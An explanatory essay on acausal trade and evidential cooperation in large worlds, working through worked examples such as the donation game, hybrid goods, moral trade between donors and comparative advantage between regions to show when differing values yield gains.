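# Where the gains from acausal trade come from, and which values benefit

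## What acausal trade is and how a gain from it is measured

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who can neither affect one another nor exchange messages. Each does something the other values, because its own choice carries information about the other's. This is either because one agent can predict the other or because the two reason so much alike that one's choice is evidence about the other's. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its goals and beliefs. It is usually applied to a universe, or a collection of universes, large enough to hold many civilisations that will never come within reach of each other. A region is a part of that whole whose resources one agent or civilisation controls and nobody outside can affect.

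Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, worked out the version of acausal trade that rests on correlation alone. It is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL (formerly "multiverse-wide superrationality"). By helping the values of others, an agent gets evidence that similar agents elsewhere are helping its own. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, reserves the term "acausal trade" for agents who reach an agreement by simulating each other, which he expects only superhuman AI systems to manage. In its wide sense, the term covers both. Treutlein sees no principled line between them, because to know what its choice is evidence of, an agent in ECL must also work out what a similar but not identical reasoner would do in a similar but not identical situation, while that reasoner is trying to work out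 the same thing about it.

### The donation game

Oesterheld introduces the mechanism with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must answer C, for cooperate, or D, for defect, without talking to the others. Answering C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, while answering D adds $5 to the player's own. The players care only about their own bank balances, and they learn from the letter that Hofstadter picked them because they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one.

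Suppose that m of the other nineteen players cooperate. A player then gets 2m dollars by cooperating and 2m + 5 by defecting, so defecting pays $5 more whatever m is. If all twenty reason this way, each gets $5, whereas each would have got 19 × $2 = $38 if all had cooperated. A player does best by defecting alone, which pays $43, and worst by cooperating alone, which pays nothing.

If the other nineteen are exact copies of the player, deciding in exactly the same circumstances, the player can no longer get $43, because no copy can defect while the rest cooperate. The choice is then between a world in which everyone gets $38 and one in which everyone gets $5. Small differences between the players, such as one reading the letter in Times New Roman and another in Arial, weaken the link between their decisions only a little. Cooperation can still pay when the link is a good deal weaker than that.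 Cooperating costs $5 and brings in $2 for each additional cooperator it leads the player to expect, so it pays if it raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5 out of nineteen, which is equivalent to raising each one's probability of cooperating by about 13 percentage points.

Hofstadter calls this way of reasoning superrationality. It works only when a player lacks strong independent evidence about what the others will choose. In one of Oesterheld's variants, a postal worker who has read the players' postcards for years, and has become very good at predicting them, tells a player that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. The player's own choice then gives no further evidence about the others' choices, so the reason to cooperate disappears. People on Earth mostly have such independent evidence about each other, which is why Oesterheld applies the argument to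 distant regions and not to neighbours.

Philosophers dispute whether any of this works. According to causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, a player should defect even against a copy. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30 percent took the causal side on Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle of this type, and about 20 percent took the other side. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, raises a different doubt. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values, with whom they have the least to trade, than with those who don't. Asking where a surplus would come from, and who would get it, means assuming for the sake of argument that such trade can work.

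### Why nothing is shipped

In the donation game, Hofstadter collects the answers and pays the players. Nobody can transfer anything between regions, so a civilisation that makes something for another's sake makes it at home and leaves it there. The beneficiary never sees the thing or hears of it, so it gains only if it cares what exists in places it will never reach. A desire for a bigger house of one's own, for example, can't be satisfied this way.

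In Oesterheld's example, one agent cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives where little of it is left. She can go on reducing it, which is worth 1 to her, or she can set up a society of happy people who make art and do science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. Another agent, who lives elsewhere, cares about art and about how interesting the world is. Her world already contains most things that could interest her, but it also contains a lot of suffering that she could relieve with little loss to her own aims. If each agent serves only her own values, her efforts do her almost no good. If each follows the rule of helping other values whenever they gain much more than her own lose, one region has less suffering and the other has more art. Both agents prefer this result, even though neither has received anything in the ordinary sense.

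Acausal trade also doesn't require two parties to help each other. An agent may have reason to benefit others who could never benefit it, because its choice may correlate with the choices of a third group that can benefit it but that it cannot benefit. "Trade" is therefore a loose term for a policy of helping that leaves each agent better off when all those who reason alike adopt it.

### The baseline and the gain

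Measuring how much an agent gains from a trade requires a measure of how good each outcome is for that agent. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes more, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number (the average weighted by probability). The scale is arbitrary, since multiplying all of an agent's numbers by 100 changes none of its choices. So a gain of 10 for one agent and 2 for another does not mean that the first gained more. The numbers do show whether each agent is better off by its own preferences.

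A utility function has linear returns to resources if each additional unit adds as much utility as the last, and diminishing returns if each additional unit adds less. For example, a collector who values the millionth stamp as much as the first has linear returns to stamps, while most people have diminishing returns to food.

The no-trade baseline is the outcome if every agent serves only its own values with its own resources. An agent's gain, or surplus, is then the difference between two expectations:

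gain = E[u | compromise] − E[u | no compromise]

Here u is the agent's own utility function and E is expected value. Measured in money, each player's gain in the donation game is $38 − $5 = $33.

In an example from Treutlein, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each cares about what both of them do. Alice's returns are linear, so her utility is the number of units the two of them spend on her goals. Bob's returns diminish within each region, so x units spent on his goals in one region give him a utility of √(2x). If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice has a utility of 10 and Bob has √10, or about 3.16. Suppose instead that Alice spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals, and Bob spends the same amount on his own goals and the remaining 3.15 on Alice's. Alice's utility rises to about 11.3 and Bob's to about 3.84. Both gain with no increase in total resources, because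 Bob's last units at home added little to his utility, and he gets more from 1.85 units in each of two regions than from 5 in one.

Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement because it makes at least one party better off and neither worse off. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no further Pareto improvement is possible. There are usually many Pareto optimal outcomes, some better for Alice and others better for Bob. The figures above come from the Nash bargaining solution, one standard way of choosing among them, which maximizes the product of the two gains.

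Parties who cannot talk need a common target to aim at. Oesterheld proposes a compromise utility function, a weighted sum of the cooperating agents' utility functions that all of them agree to maximise. If they use different weights, they can miss gains that would benefit everyone. For example, if Alice would give up two units of her utility to get Bob one, while Bob would give up only one of his to get her one, each can shift effort a little and both come out ahead. Treutlein proves that, under some smoothness conditions, a Pareto optimal result requires everyone to maximise the same weighted sum. How to set the weights is a separate and harder question. His proof covers agents whose utility functions add up the contributions of the different regions, such as someone who cares about total happiness, but not someone who cares about average happiness across all regions, or who wants a proof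 of some theorem to exist somewhere and has no use for a second copy.

The measured gain can depend on the baseline. Oesterheld describes the formula above as the most naive view of the gain. He also considers comparing what an agent should expect if it cooperates with what it should expect if it defects. In the donation game, the two measures agree when the correlation is perfect and differ when it is not. If a player's cooperation makes each of the others only 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate, the second measure gives 19 × $2 × 0.5 − $5 = $14, whereas the first gives $33. The second measure is the relevant one for deciding whether to join, while the first suits the question of where a surplus comes from because it is the total available to each player if everyone cooperates.

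Treutlein worries about what "no compromise" means. He treats the baseline as a disagreement point, the term in bargaining theory for what happens if talks break down. ECL involves no talks, so nothing determines what would happen if they failed. The natural candidate is that everyone serves their own values. Another is the threat point, where each party chooses its fallback to strengthen its bargaining position. In one of his two-player games, the compromise computed from the threat point gives one player 2.75, but that player would have got 3 if both had served their own values. Because nobody makes threats in ECL, he thinks they should matter less there than in ordinary bargaining.

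But self-service has its own problem, which Treutlein illustrates with three players. When each serves only itself, two of them get 5 each and the third gets 15, because it happens to like what the other two do for themselves. If those two cooperate on a goal they share, they get 8 each, and the third, which is not part of the deal, drops to 5. The pair would also reject any wider agreement that restored the third player to 15, since they can do better without it. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using self-service as the disagreement point. The argument is about which compromises would be stable, however, and the no-trade baseline can still be used to measure who is better off. Measured this way, a trade can produce losses for bystanders as well as gains for the partners.

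### When helping others beats helping oneself

Oesterheld derives a simple rule for the symmetric case. Suppose there are n agents whose decisions correlate perfectly. Each can produce either b_u units of utility for itself or b_other units for each of k cooperators picked at random. Because the decisions correlate perfectly, the only cases to compare are the one where every agent produces for itself and the one where every agent produces for others.

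If one agent helps itself, all do, and each ends up with b_u. If one agent helps others, all do. Any given helper then picks a particular agent with probability k/n, and there are n helpers, so that agent can expect

n × (k/n) × b_other = k × b_other.

Helping is therefore better exactly when k × b_other > b_u, and the gain over the baseline is k × b_other − b_u. The donation game is an example, with k = 19, b_other = 2 and b_u = 5.

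The result does not depend on the number of agents, so once the universe contains enough cooperators for the argument to apply, a larger universe does not by itself make helping more attractive. The agent's own values also get no priority. With k = 1, an agent should serve a stranger's goals whenever it can do so even slightly more efficiently than its own, although it has no concern for the stranger.

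The rule is this simple because it rests on strong assumptions, which Oesterheld calls unrealistic. It assumes that the agents' decisions are perfectly correlated, that every agent faces the same choice with the same payoffs, and that all can benefit equally from what happens in other regions. It also assumes that units of utility can be compared between agents, which is doubtful because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Finally, it assumes that the agents' goals are independent, meaning that a benefit to one is on average neither good nor bad for the rest. If the correlation is imperfect, the benefit has to be larger to justify cooperating. In one of Oesterheld's calculations, another agent cooperates with probability 0.8 if the first does and 0.2 if it does not. The benefit on offer then has to be more than 1/(0.8 − 0.2), or five thirds, of what the first agent gives up by cooperating.

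Treutlein's model relaxes the symmetry. He sorts agents into types by their values and circumstances, and asks what an agent of one type should believe about how common the others are. When there are very many regions, what an agent does in its own region barely affects its total, but the combined loss from all agents of its type giving something up does matter. A compromise benefits a type if what the other types contribute, weighted by how common they are, outweighs what agents of its own type give up, weighted by how common those are. Suppose a tenth of all agents share my values and each gives up 6 units by my measure, while each of the other agents contributes 1. The gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3 units per region, even though each agent who shares my values gives up six times what each other agent contributes. If everyone shared my values, there would be no gain because no other type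 would exist to contribute.

All these calculations depend on five conditions that Oesterheld thinks must hold for an agent to profit from such cooperation. The agent must care at least partly about states of the world, not only about its own actions or states of mind. It must care about what happens in the regions where other cooperators might be. Those others must be able to work out its values in enough detail to act on them, and they must have the power to do so. Finally, the exchange must produce a surplus, so that everyone is better off when all cooperate than when each serves only itself. Whether it does depends on how the parties' values and resources differ.

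## When differing values produce a gain and when they do not

Two agents who want different things do not always have something to trade. Oesterheld describes a case in which two agents have nothing to trade, although their wants could hardly differ more.

### The Maximizer Monarchs

Suppose a queen who cares only about how many paperclips exist rules one universe, and a king who cares only about how many staples exist rules another. Each has a hundred tons of steel and knows that the other exists, and they use the same decision algorithm. Both are equally good at making either item, and a ton of steel yields a ton of paperclips or a ton of staples.

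Without any deal, the queen makes 100 tons of paperclips and the king makes 100 tons of staples. If she turns x tons of her steel into staples for him and he turns y tons of his into paperclips for her, she ends up with 100 − x + y tons of paperclips and he ends up with 100 + x − y tons of staples. These amounts add up to 200 whatever x and y are, so one monarch can gain only what the other loses, which game theorists call a zero-sum situation. Because the monarchs decide alike, x will equal y, and both will be back at 100. If the king had 300 tons of steel instead, the total would be 400 whatever x and y were, and any gain for one monarch would still be an equal loss for the other.

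The monarchs meet all of Oesterheld's conditions for acausal trade except the need for a surplus. Neither can do the other a favour that the receiver gains more from than the giver loses. To compare these losses and gains, Oesterheld scales the monarchs' utilities so that each assigns the same value to a multiverse in which all the metal has been made into their own favourite item. The conclusion doesn't depend on this choice of scale, since no division of the metal is better for one monarch without being worse for the other.

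Values can also be too similar for trade. *Universes can specialize*, a post on the forum LessWrong about what acausal trade would do with a universe's resources, points out that trade would be pointless if everyone came to hold the same preferences. Oesterheld thinks cases like the monarchs' are rare. Most resources suit some goals better than others, so regions can specialise. Many goals, unlike making paperclips and making staples, can also be achieved together. For example, he notes that a society's citizens can be both happy and virtuous.

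### Hybrid goods

Suppose two people own galaxies of equal size, and one values only pleasure while the other values only freedom. Without trade, the first fills their galaxy with minds that feel as much pleasure as possible and have no say in anything. The second fills theirs with people who have every option open to them, many of whom make themselves miserable. Each owner cares equally about what happens in both galaxies and sees nothing of value in what the other has built.

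They could instead both build a hybrid good, one thing that satisfies several value systems fairly well. Here that might be a society whose members run their own lives and mostly enjoy them.

Let an owner's best use of one galaxy count as 1 and an empty galaxy as 0, and let s be the share of that best outcome that a galaxy of the hybrid provides. (Utility functions have no natural zero, so "twice as good" means nothing until someone picks one.) Suppose there are n owners of equal galaxies, each with linear returns. Without a deal, each has a value of 1, all of it from its own galaxy. If all of them build the hybrid, each has n galaxies worth s apiece:

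value with the hybrid = n × s.

Because each owner started with 1, n × s is also the factor by which its value grows.

For two owners, a hybrid that is 60 percent as good as the ideal (s = 0.6) gives each of them 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, a gain of a fifth. Even a perfect hybrid would only double their value, because there are only two galaxies. At s = 0.5 they gain nothing. With n owners, the gain disappears at s = 1/n, because they could get that much without a hybrid by dividing every galaxy into n equal parcels, one for each value. The monarchs can't do better than this. A universe that is half paperclips and half staples is worth 0.5 to each of them, so two such universes are worth 1, which is what each had before.

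Adding more owners increases the gain only if the quality of the hybrid doesn't fall too far. A hundred owners could in principle multiply their value by a hundred, but a hybrid designed for a hundred different value systems may suit each of them very badly. If its quality is s = 0.02, it only doubles their value, which is the same gain that two owners get from a perfect hybrid.

The n in this formula counts value systems, not galaxies. Suppose there are a thousand galaxies, and those who value pleasure and those who value freedom own 500 each. If both sides build the hybrid everywhere, each side's value goes from 500 to 1,000 × s, again a factor of 2s. If the sides are unequal, the value for a side that owns a fraction p of the galaxies is multiplied by s/p. Holders of 80 percent therefore gain only if the hybrid is more than 80 percent as good as their ideal, while holders of 1 percent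 would double their value with a hybrid that was 2 percent as good.

Each owner would still prefer that only the others switch to the hybrid. An owner that sticks to its own favourite while everyone else switches gets 1 + (n − 1) × s, which is more than n × s whenever s is below 1. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes the same temptation for consensus goods, which very many people value at least a little. This is the donation game again, and the quality of the hybrid determines how strongly the owners' choices must correlate for switching to be worthwhile. An owner that switches loses 1 − s and gains s for each additional owner it can then expect to switch. Among a hundred owners, switching to a hybrid with s = 0.5 breaks even at one additional switcher. With s = 0.02 it takes 49 of the other 99, so a correlation strong enough to justify switching to a good hybrid may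 be too weak for a poor one.

The owners also don't have to like the hybrid equally. Suppose it is worth 0.9 per galaxy to the pleasure owner and only 0.3 to the freedom owner. If both build it everywhere, the pleasure owner gets 1.8, but the freedom owner gets 0.6, less than the 1 it would get alone. Both gain if the pleasure owner fills a whole galaxy with the hybrid while the freedom owner uses a quarter of a galaxy for it and keeps the rest for pure freedom. The pleasure owner then gets 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125, and the freedom owner gets 0.3 × 1.25 + 0.75 = 1.125. With linear returns, two owners can always find a mixture that benefits both if the hybrid's values to each of them add up to more than 1.

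### Trade between moral views

Much of this reasoning comes from work on compromise between people who can talk to each other. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two ideologies racing to build an AI powerful enough to give its owners control of the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if it means removing most habitats. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning, so if it values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, its expected value is 50.

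Tomasik's compromise removes 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the big animals don't depend on. It keeps some examples of everything, and it adds robot animals and simulations of wildlife without the suffering. He supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as complete victory. Each side is then certain to get about 60 percent of the value of complete victory.

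Tomasik's factions are fighting over a single future, whereas acausal traders already hold a region each. The arithmetic is the same if both sides care about the total across regions. If each ideology controls half the regions, the average region is worth 50 to each of them without a compromise and 60 with one, so the compromise is a hybrid with n = 2 and s = 0.6. Tomasik also considers a case where the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning. On a curve of possible compromises that he picks for illustration, the Nash bargaining solution gives the ecologists about 88 instead of 80 and the welfarists about 34 instead of 20, so the weaker side gains more, as the s/p formula suggests.

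Tomasik is too generous in expecting a gain from compromise whenever two sets of values are not complete opposites. A paperclip maximiser has nothing against staples, so its values aren't the opposite of a staple maximiser's. Yet he grants in a footnote that mutually exclusive values like these offer no strict gain to risk-neutral parties. If the paperclip maximiser has twice the power of the staple maximiser, it is indifferent between a guaranteed two thirds of the resources and a two-thirds chance of getting everything. Whether two sets of values are compatible therefore depends partly on what the world allows people to build.

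In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses the title phrase for trade that becomes possible because the parties' moral views differ. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think that animals matter morally, although he enjoys many vegetarian dishes. They agree that he will give up meat and she will give 1 percent of her income to the poor. Paul thinks the extra several hundred dollars a year for poverty relief is well worth his small sacrifice. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

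Each of them does something that sacrifices little by their own values and is important by the other's, rather than building a hybrid. The monarchs could never do this. Ord distinguishes it from ordinary exchange between moral people. If the directors of two charities swap a car for a website redesign, both may think the world is better for it, but the swap was possible because their needs differed, and it would have worked just as well if their moral views had been identical.

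Ord also considers what happens when every joint project favours one side. Two people could achieve more on a Sunday afternoon by working together on one project than separately on two, but each values the other's project so much less that joining it would be slightly worse than working alone. They can take turns choosing the project if the occasion recurs. Otherwise, they can toss a coin, or the person whose project is chosen can redirect some charitable donations to a cause the other prefers. In the earlier example, the three quarters of a galaxy set aside for pure freedom is a side payment like these donations, except that the freedom owner has to make it to itself, expecting the pleasure owner to build the hybrid elsewhere.

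The possible size of such gains is unclear. Ord doubts that moral trade could match ordinary trade, partly because ordinary trade may already capture most of the benefit of dividing labour. He also sees no obvious way to add up improvements across moral views. The n × s calculation doesn't provide one, because it gives each owner a factor on that owner's own scale.

### Opposed efforts

Outright opposition can leave more room for trade than the monarchs' indifference. In Ord's second example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and her colleague Christopher plans to give the same amount to a gun control charity. The charities are fighting over the same bill, so the donations offset each other. Rebecca and Christopher also both think well of Oxfam, which fights poverty. Each would rather have $2,000 go to Oxfam than $1,000 go to either side of the gun debate, so they agree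 to give their money to Oxfam instead.

To fit this into the calculation for hybrids, let r be the value to one owner of a galaxy that another owner has filled with its own favourite. The value without a deal is then 1 + (n − 1) × r. For two owners, a shared project is an improvement if

s > (1 + r)/2.

In the examples so far, r was 0 and the shared project had to be more than half as good as each side's favourite. When each side's favourite is exactly as bad for the other as it is good for its supporters, r is −1, and both sides gain from any shared project that has some value to both. Ord works through a case in between. If Rebecca and Christopher each believe that their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, two opposing gifts of $1,000 are worth the same to each of them as $500 for their own side, so r is −0.5. They should make the deal if a dollar to Oxfam is worth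 more to each of them than 25 cents to their own campaign, which is the same threshold the formula gives.

The deal also works with other imbalances. If the gun control charity is twice as effective, Christopher can match Rebecca with half as much money. If the charities are equally effective but he was planning to give $10,000, they can each cancel $1,000 and he can send the remaining $9,000 to the campaign. No deal works between two people who oppose each other on everything. If there is nothing else they both value, they are in the monarchs' position or worse.

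By the same inequality, owners whose values already overlap gain less from a hybrid, and can even lose from it. Suppose the freedom owner's citizens are moderately happy, so the pleasure owner values that galaxy at 0.3, and the freedom owner values the pleasure owner's galaxy at 0.3 too. Each then has 1.3 without a deal. The hybrid with s = 0.6, which was worth building when r was 0, would give each only 1.2. Overlap also shrinks the gains in large groups. For a hundred owners with s = 0.5, the hybrid multiplies value by 50 if r is 0, but only by about 4.6 if r is 0.1, because each owner already has 10.9 without a deal.

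Agents in separate regions can't obstruct one another as gun campaigners do, but their efforts can still cancel out if both sides care about the total across regions. If one civilisation spreads wilderness across its region and another clears wilderness from its own to prevent suffering, each offsets some of what the other achieved. Oesterheld adopts Ord's idea as a rule of thumb for such cases. When cooperators disagree about an issue and the two sides have roughly equal numbers or resources, neither side should act on it, and both should put their effort into something else. To follow this rule, though, an agent has to estimate the balance of opinion in places it can't observe. If agents wrongly assume an even split, the stronger side gives up an advantage it would have kept in Ord's version, where its unmatched money still goes to the campaign.

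On Earth, people seldom cancel their donations in this way, even though they can negotiate. Ord had suggested it by 2008, and Tomasik lists possible reasons why it hasn't caught on. Each side may overrate its own effectiveness, or the weaker side may insist on a one-to-one exchange because accepting any other ratio would mean admitting that it is weaker. Organisations also do more than campaign. Planned Parenthood, for instance, provides medical services as well as lobbying for abortion rights. And some donors may give mainly to show which side they are on, in which case a donation to Oxfam is no substitute.

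At least one website has tried to create a market. Before the 2012 US presidential election, Repledge offered to match donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and send the matched money to charity. It went offline before anyone could trade. Ord presumes this was because of unresolved legal questions, since the Federal Election Commission had split 3–3 on a request for advice. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether donors would have wanted the service.

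### How good can a hybrid be?

The size of the gain depends heavily on s, and the published views about s are mostly intuitions. *Universes can specialize* distinguishes compromises involving flexible preferences from those involving rigid goals. For example, many different worlds would suit someone who dislikes suffering and wants all sentient beings to have somewhat happy and meaningful lives, but does not need those lives to be extremely happy or the beings to be numerous. The post accepts compromises of the first kind. Its author doubts that combining rigid goals, such as maximising paperclips, staples or happiness, would achieve much, and expects specialisation between universes to matter more, but acknowledges that other people have the opposite intuition.

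Emery Cooper, one of the experts the author consulted, is among those who expect more from hybrids. In an off-the-cuff reply quoted in the post, Cooper predicts that "compromise goods will be a big deal" because many values concern groups of complex minds. Such values are partly compatible, and some of the resources used to satisfy one also help satisfy another.

A simple model shows how much overlapping costs could contribute. Suppose that each owner wants minds with one particular feature, and that a fraction f of the cost of such a mind goes on things that every owner needs, such as the energy to run it. The remaining 1 − f pays for the feature. A mind with all n features then costs f + n × (1 − f) times as much as a mind with one, so

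s = 1/(f + n × (1 − f)).

If nine tenths of the cost is common to all, s is 0.91 for two owners, who multiply their value by about 1.8, and 0.09 for a hundred owners, who multiply theirs by about 9. The multiplier stays below 1/(1 − f), which here is 10, however many owners join. If only half the cost is common, s is 0.02 for a hundred owners, and they not quite double their value. With no common cost, s falls to 1/n and the owners gain nothing, like the monarchs.

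Cooper's argument therefore works well for people who want roughly the same kind of mind but disagree about the details. However, the model is biased in favor of hybrids because it assumes that the features don't interfere with each other. Freedom includes the freedom to make painful mistakes, so a freer mind may feel less pleasure, and sharing machinery doesn't make up for that loss.

A strict maximiser of pleasure poses a harder problem, because it may not want complex minds at all. Suppose that the simplest device capable of feeling pleasure produces a thousand times as much of it per unit of energy as a free person does. A galaxy of happy, free people then gives the pleasure owner about 0.001 of what it would get from a galaxy of those devices. The freedom owner's share can't be more than 1, so the two shares add up to 1.001 at most, and the pair can gain almost nothing from a trade.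 Having a hundred equal owners wouldn't help, because a hybrid of free people would leave the pleasure owner with a tenth of what it had. The thousandfold figure is invented, but any large gap would have the same effect, and the post's scepticism seems right in cases like this.

Rigid goals don't always exclude each other, though. Tomasik imagines a design for staples that leaves room for paperclips inside them, which would let a staple maximiser help a paperclip maximiser with little loss to its own goal. Whether this helps depends on what is scarce. It would do nothing for the monarchs, because a paperclip inside a staple takes as much steel as a paperclip anywhere else, but it would help if they were short of space rather than steel.

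Two maximisers can also share a region without sharing any object in it if they need different inputs. In another of Tomasik's examples, paperclip makers want planets with iron and carbon, while the builders of happy simulations want stars for energy, so the two factions would swap planets for stars. Owners of separate regions can't swap anything, but a paperclip maker could run happy simulations on starlight it didn't need, and a simulation builder could turn its spare planets into paperclips. Each region would then come close to the ideal for both, with s near 1, even though both goals are completely rigid. The weak point is the assumption that either of them has anything to spare. A determined paperclip maker would probably find a use for starlight in mining and refining, and each such use would increase the number of paperclips it lost by giving the starlight up.

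The disagreement is less about whether hybrids can work than about what agents with large resources will want. Most moral views today concern humans and other animals, which favours Cooper. *Universes can specialize* starts with someone who has reflected at length and arrived at a linear utility function, and such a person is much more likely to have a single most efficient object in mind. Cooper doesn't expect hybrids to replace specialisation, however, and thinks it plausible that universes with different laws of physics should specialise a good deal.

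## Unequal resources and local comparative advantage

If regions differ in what can be made efficiently there, each owner can specialise in what its region makes most efficiently, even if only someone else wants it. The gain depends on how much the regions differ and has no fixed limit, whereas even a perfect hybrid can only double what two owners have.

### Two regions and two goods

Suppose a unit of resources yields 4 X or 6 Y in region A, and 2 X or 1 Y in region B. Each region has 100 units. A's owner wants only X, B's owner wants only Y, and each cares about the total across both regions. Without trade, A's owner gets 400 X and B's owner gets 100 Y.

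A is better at making both goods, but its owner can still gain from trading with B because the two regions give up different amounts of one good to make the other. B has a comparative advantage in X because it gives up only half a Y to make an extra X, whereas A gives up 1.5 Y. A has a comparative advantage in Y because it gives up two thirds of an X to make an extra Y, whereas B gives up 2 X. Each owner happens to live in the region with a comparative advantage in the other's favourite good.

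If B's owner moves one unit from Y to X, the world has 1 less Y and 2 more X. A's owner can replace the missing Y by moving a sixth of a unit from X to Y, which gives up two thirds of an X and leaves a net gain of 1⅓ X. If B makes only X, producing 200 X, and A puts 60 units into X and 40 into Y, the totals are 440 X and 240 Y, so both owners are better off.

Other splits would also work. If A spends y units on Y, its owner gets 600 − 4y of X and B's owner gets 6y of Y, and both gain as long as y is between 16⅔ and 50. Almost all the gain goes to A's owner near the bottom of that range, where they get up to 533 X, and to B's owner near the top, where they get up to 300 Y. The Nash bargaining solution is at the midpoint, with 467 X and 200 Y.

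If the owners swap tastes, the gain vanishes. The regions differ as much as before, but each owner already lives in the region with a comparative advantage in making what it wants. A's owner now wants Y and makes 600 of it, while B's owner wants X and makes 200. Suppose B's owner gives up 2 X to make 1 Y for A's owner. To replace those 2 X, A's owner would have to give up 3 Y, leaving the pair 2 Y worse off.

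For each region, take the ratio of the amount it can make of the other owner's good to the amount it can make of its own owner's good. Trade can benefit both owners only if the product of the two regions' ratios is above 1. The product is 6/4 × 2/1 = 3 with the original tastes and 4/6 × 1/2 = 1/3 after the swap. If B could make 2 X or 3 Y, the product would be exactly 1. A would then be twice as productive as B at everything, but the owners would still have nothing to trade, like the paperclip and staple monarchs. Unequal resources produce a gain only when the inequality is greater for some goods than for others.

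The gain can be very large. Suppose each of two equal regions can produce either 1 unit of its owner's favourite good or c units of the other owner's favourite good. If both owners produce the other's favourite, each gets c units of their own favourite instead of 1.

### Superrational cake cutting

Regions can also differ in what they hold. Oesterheld illustrates this with three players who decide in similar ways and own different amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake. They know each other's tastes but can't communicate, and each may send one box of cake to each of the others. Utility grows in proportion to the cake eaten. The table shows a redistribution he proposes, with utilities calculated from the players' tastes.

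| Player | Value of one strawberry cake | Value of one vanilla cake | Starts with | Ends with | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla | 3 → 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla | 1 strawberry | 3 → 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry | 2 vanilla | 1 → 2 |

There are two strawberry and four vanilla cakes both before and after the trade. Everyone gains because player 2, who loves strawberry, started with only vanilla. In acausal trade, nobody can send cake between regions, so the nearest equivalent is a civilisation that has plenty of a material it has little use for and uses it to build, in its own region, things that others would like to exist.

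Even in this small game, it is hard to agree on a division without talking. Oesterheld notes that infinitely many divisions would make everyone better off. A player who sends player 2 some strawberry cake can't tell whether that is evidence of getting vanilla in return, or how much. Oesterheld's own division can be improved if player 1 then gives player 3 the strawberry cake for a vanilla one, which raises player 1 to 6 and leaves nobody worse off. His division is also generous to player 1, who can reach 5 without sending anyone anything. Players 2 and 3 could get 4 and 3, respectively, by trading only with each other.

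### Where an advantage could come from

The largest differences in resources would be between universes with different physical laws, and some of those universes might not contain atoms. A structure that is hard or impossible to build in one could be easy to build in another. Regions with the same laws probably differ much less. According to the standard model of cosmology, matter is spread evenly on scales above about 250 million light years, and the observable universe has a radius of 46.5 billion light years. Two civilisations that each control a large part of such a universe should therefore have much the same raw materials. It would also be difficult for a civilisation to work out what its own physics is relatively good for. It might have to simulate other universes accurately, and string theory may allow something like 10^500 combinations of physical parameters.

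If agents want as much as possible of some good, a universe's size alone gives it no comparative advantage, because a universe ten times larger can make ten times more of everything. Size does matter for more unusual preferences. For example, someone might want entire universes arranged in a certain way and care only about how many there are. Arranging a small universe uses far fewer resources that could have made other things, so small universes have a comparative advantage in satisfying this preference. However, so many small universes could do this that none could expect much in return.

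Comparative advantage can also depend on what a region already contains. A civilisation surrounded by empty space is well placed to build a vast and mostly empty temple, and one with dense sources of energy is well placed to run computers. If the first wants computers and the second wants the temple, each should build what the other wants. Neighbours are another local resource. A civilisation in a crowded region with frequent wars can make peace or save cultures from extinction. One without neighbours lacks those opportunities, but it can fill its space without disturbing anybody.

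Skill may be less useful for trade, because agents tend to become skilled at what they care about. Oesterheld imagines civilisations of mathematicians who want there to be as much interesting mathematical knowledge as possible. They are the best mathematicians in the multiverse and not particularly good at anything else. Outsiders can hardly help them, because the mathematicians will probably find any interesting theorem that outsiders could prove, and a second discovery adds nothing. They resemble the owners in the swapped version of the two-region example, who were already in the right place. The mathematicians therefore have less reason to help anyone else.

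Imperfect knowledge of what others want also favours self-service. A queen who doesn't know exactly which staples the king likes will be worse at making them. Suppose that an owner working for a stranger achieves only a fraction q of what it could with a perfect understanding of the stranger's values. Each of the two ratios in the test is then multiplied by q, so their product is multiplied by q². For trade to beat self-service in the two-region example, 3 × q² must exceed 1, so q must be above about 0.58.

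Writers disagree about how close a guess has to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, argues that human values are fragile. A mind that had all of them except the dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience for ever. Oesterheld thinks this overstates the problem, since such a world would still be much better than one full of suffering, though he admits that his own concern for welfare may influence that judgement. He also points out that a cooperator doesn't have to help any particular species. A near miss helps nobody if the values of evolved beings form small clusters with nothing in between. But if those values fill a continuous area, a near miss helps someone slightly different from the intended beneficiary, which is just as good for cooperation. He leans towards the continuous picture because a large enough multiverse should contain many variations on any value system,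 such as one based on a Bible that requires fasting during Ramadan.

### Increasing returns

So far, each good has taken the same resources per unit however much of it a region made. In the Ever-improving Maximizer Monarchs, Oesterheld returns to the paperclip queen and the staple king, who each have a hundred tons of steel, and supposes that both become more efficient at making an item the more of it they make. Total output is then highest if each monarch makes only one kind of item, and they can't do better than each making their own favourite.

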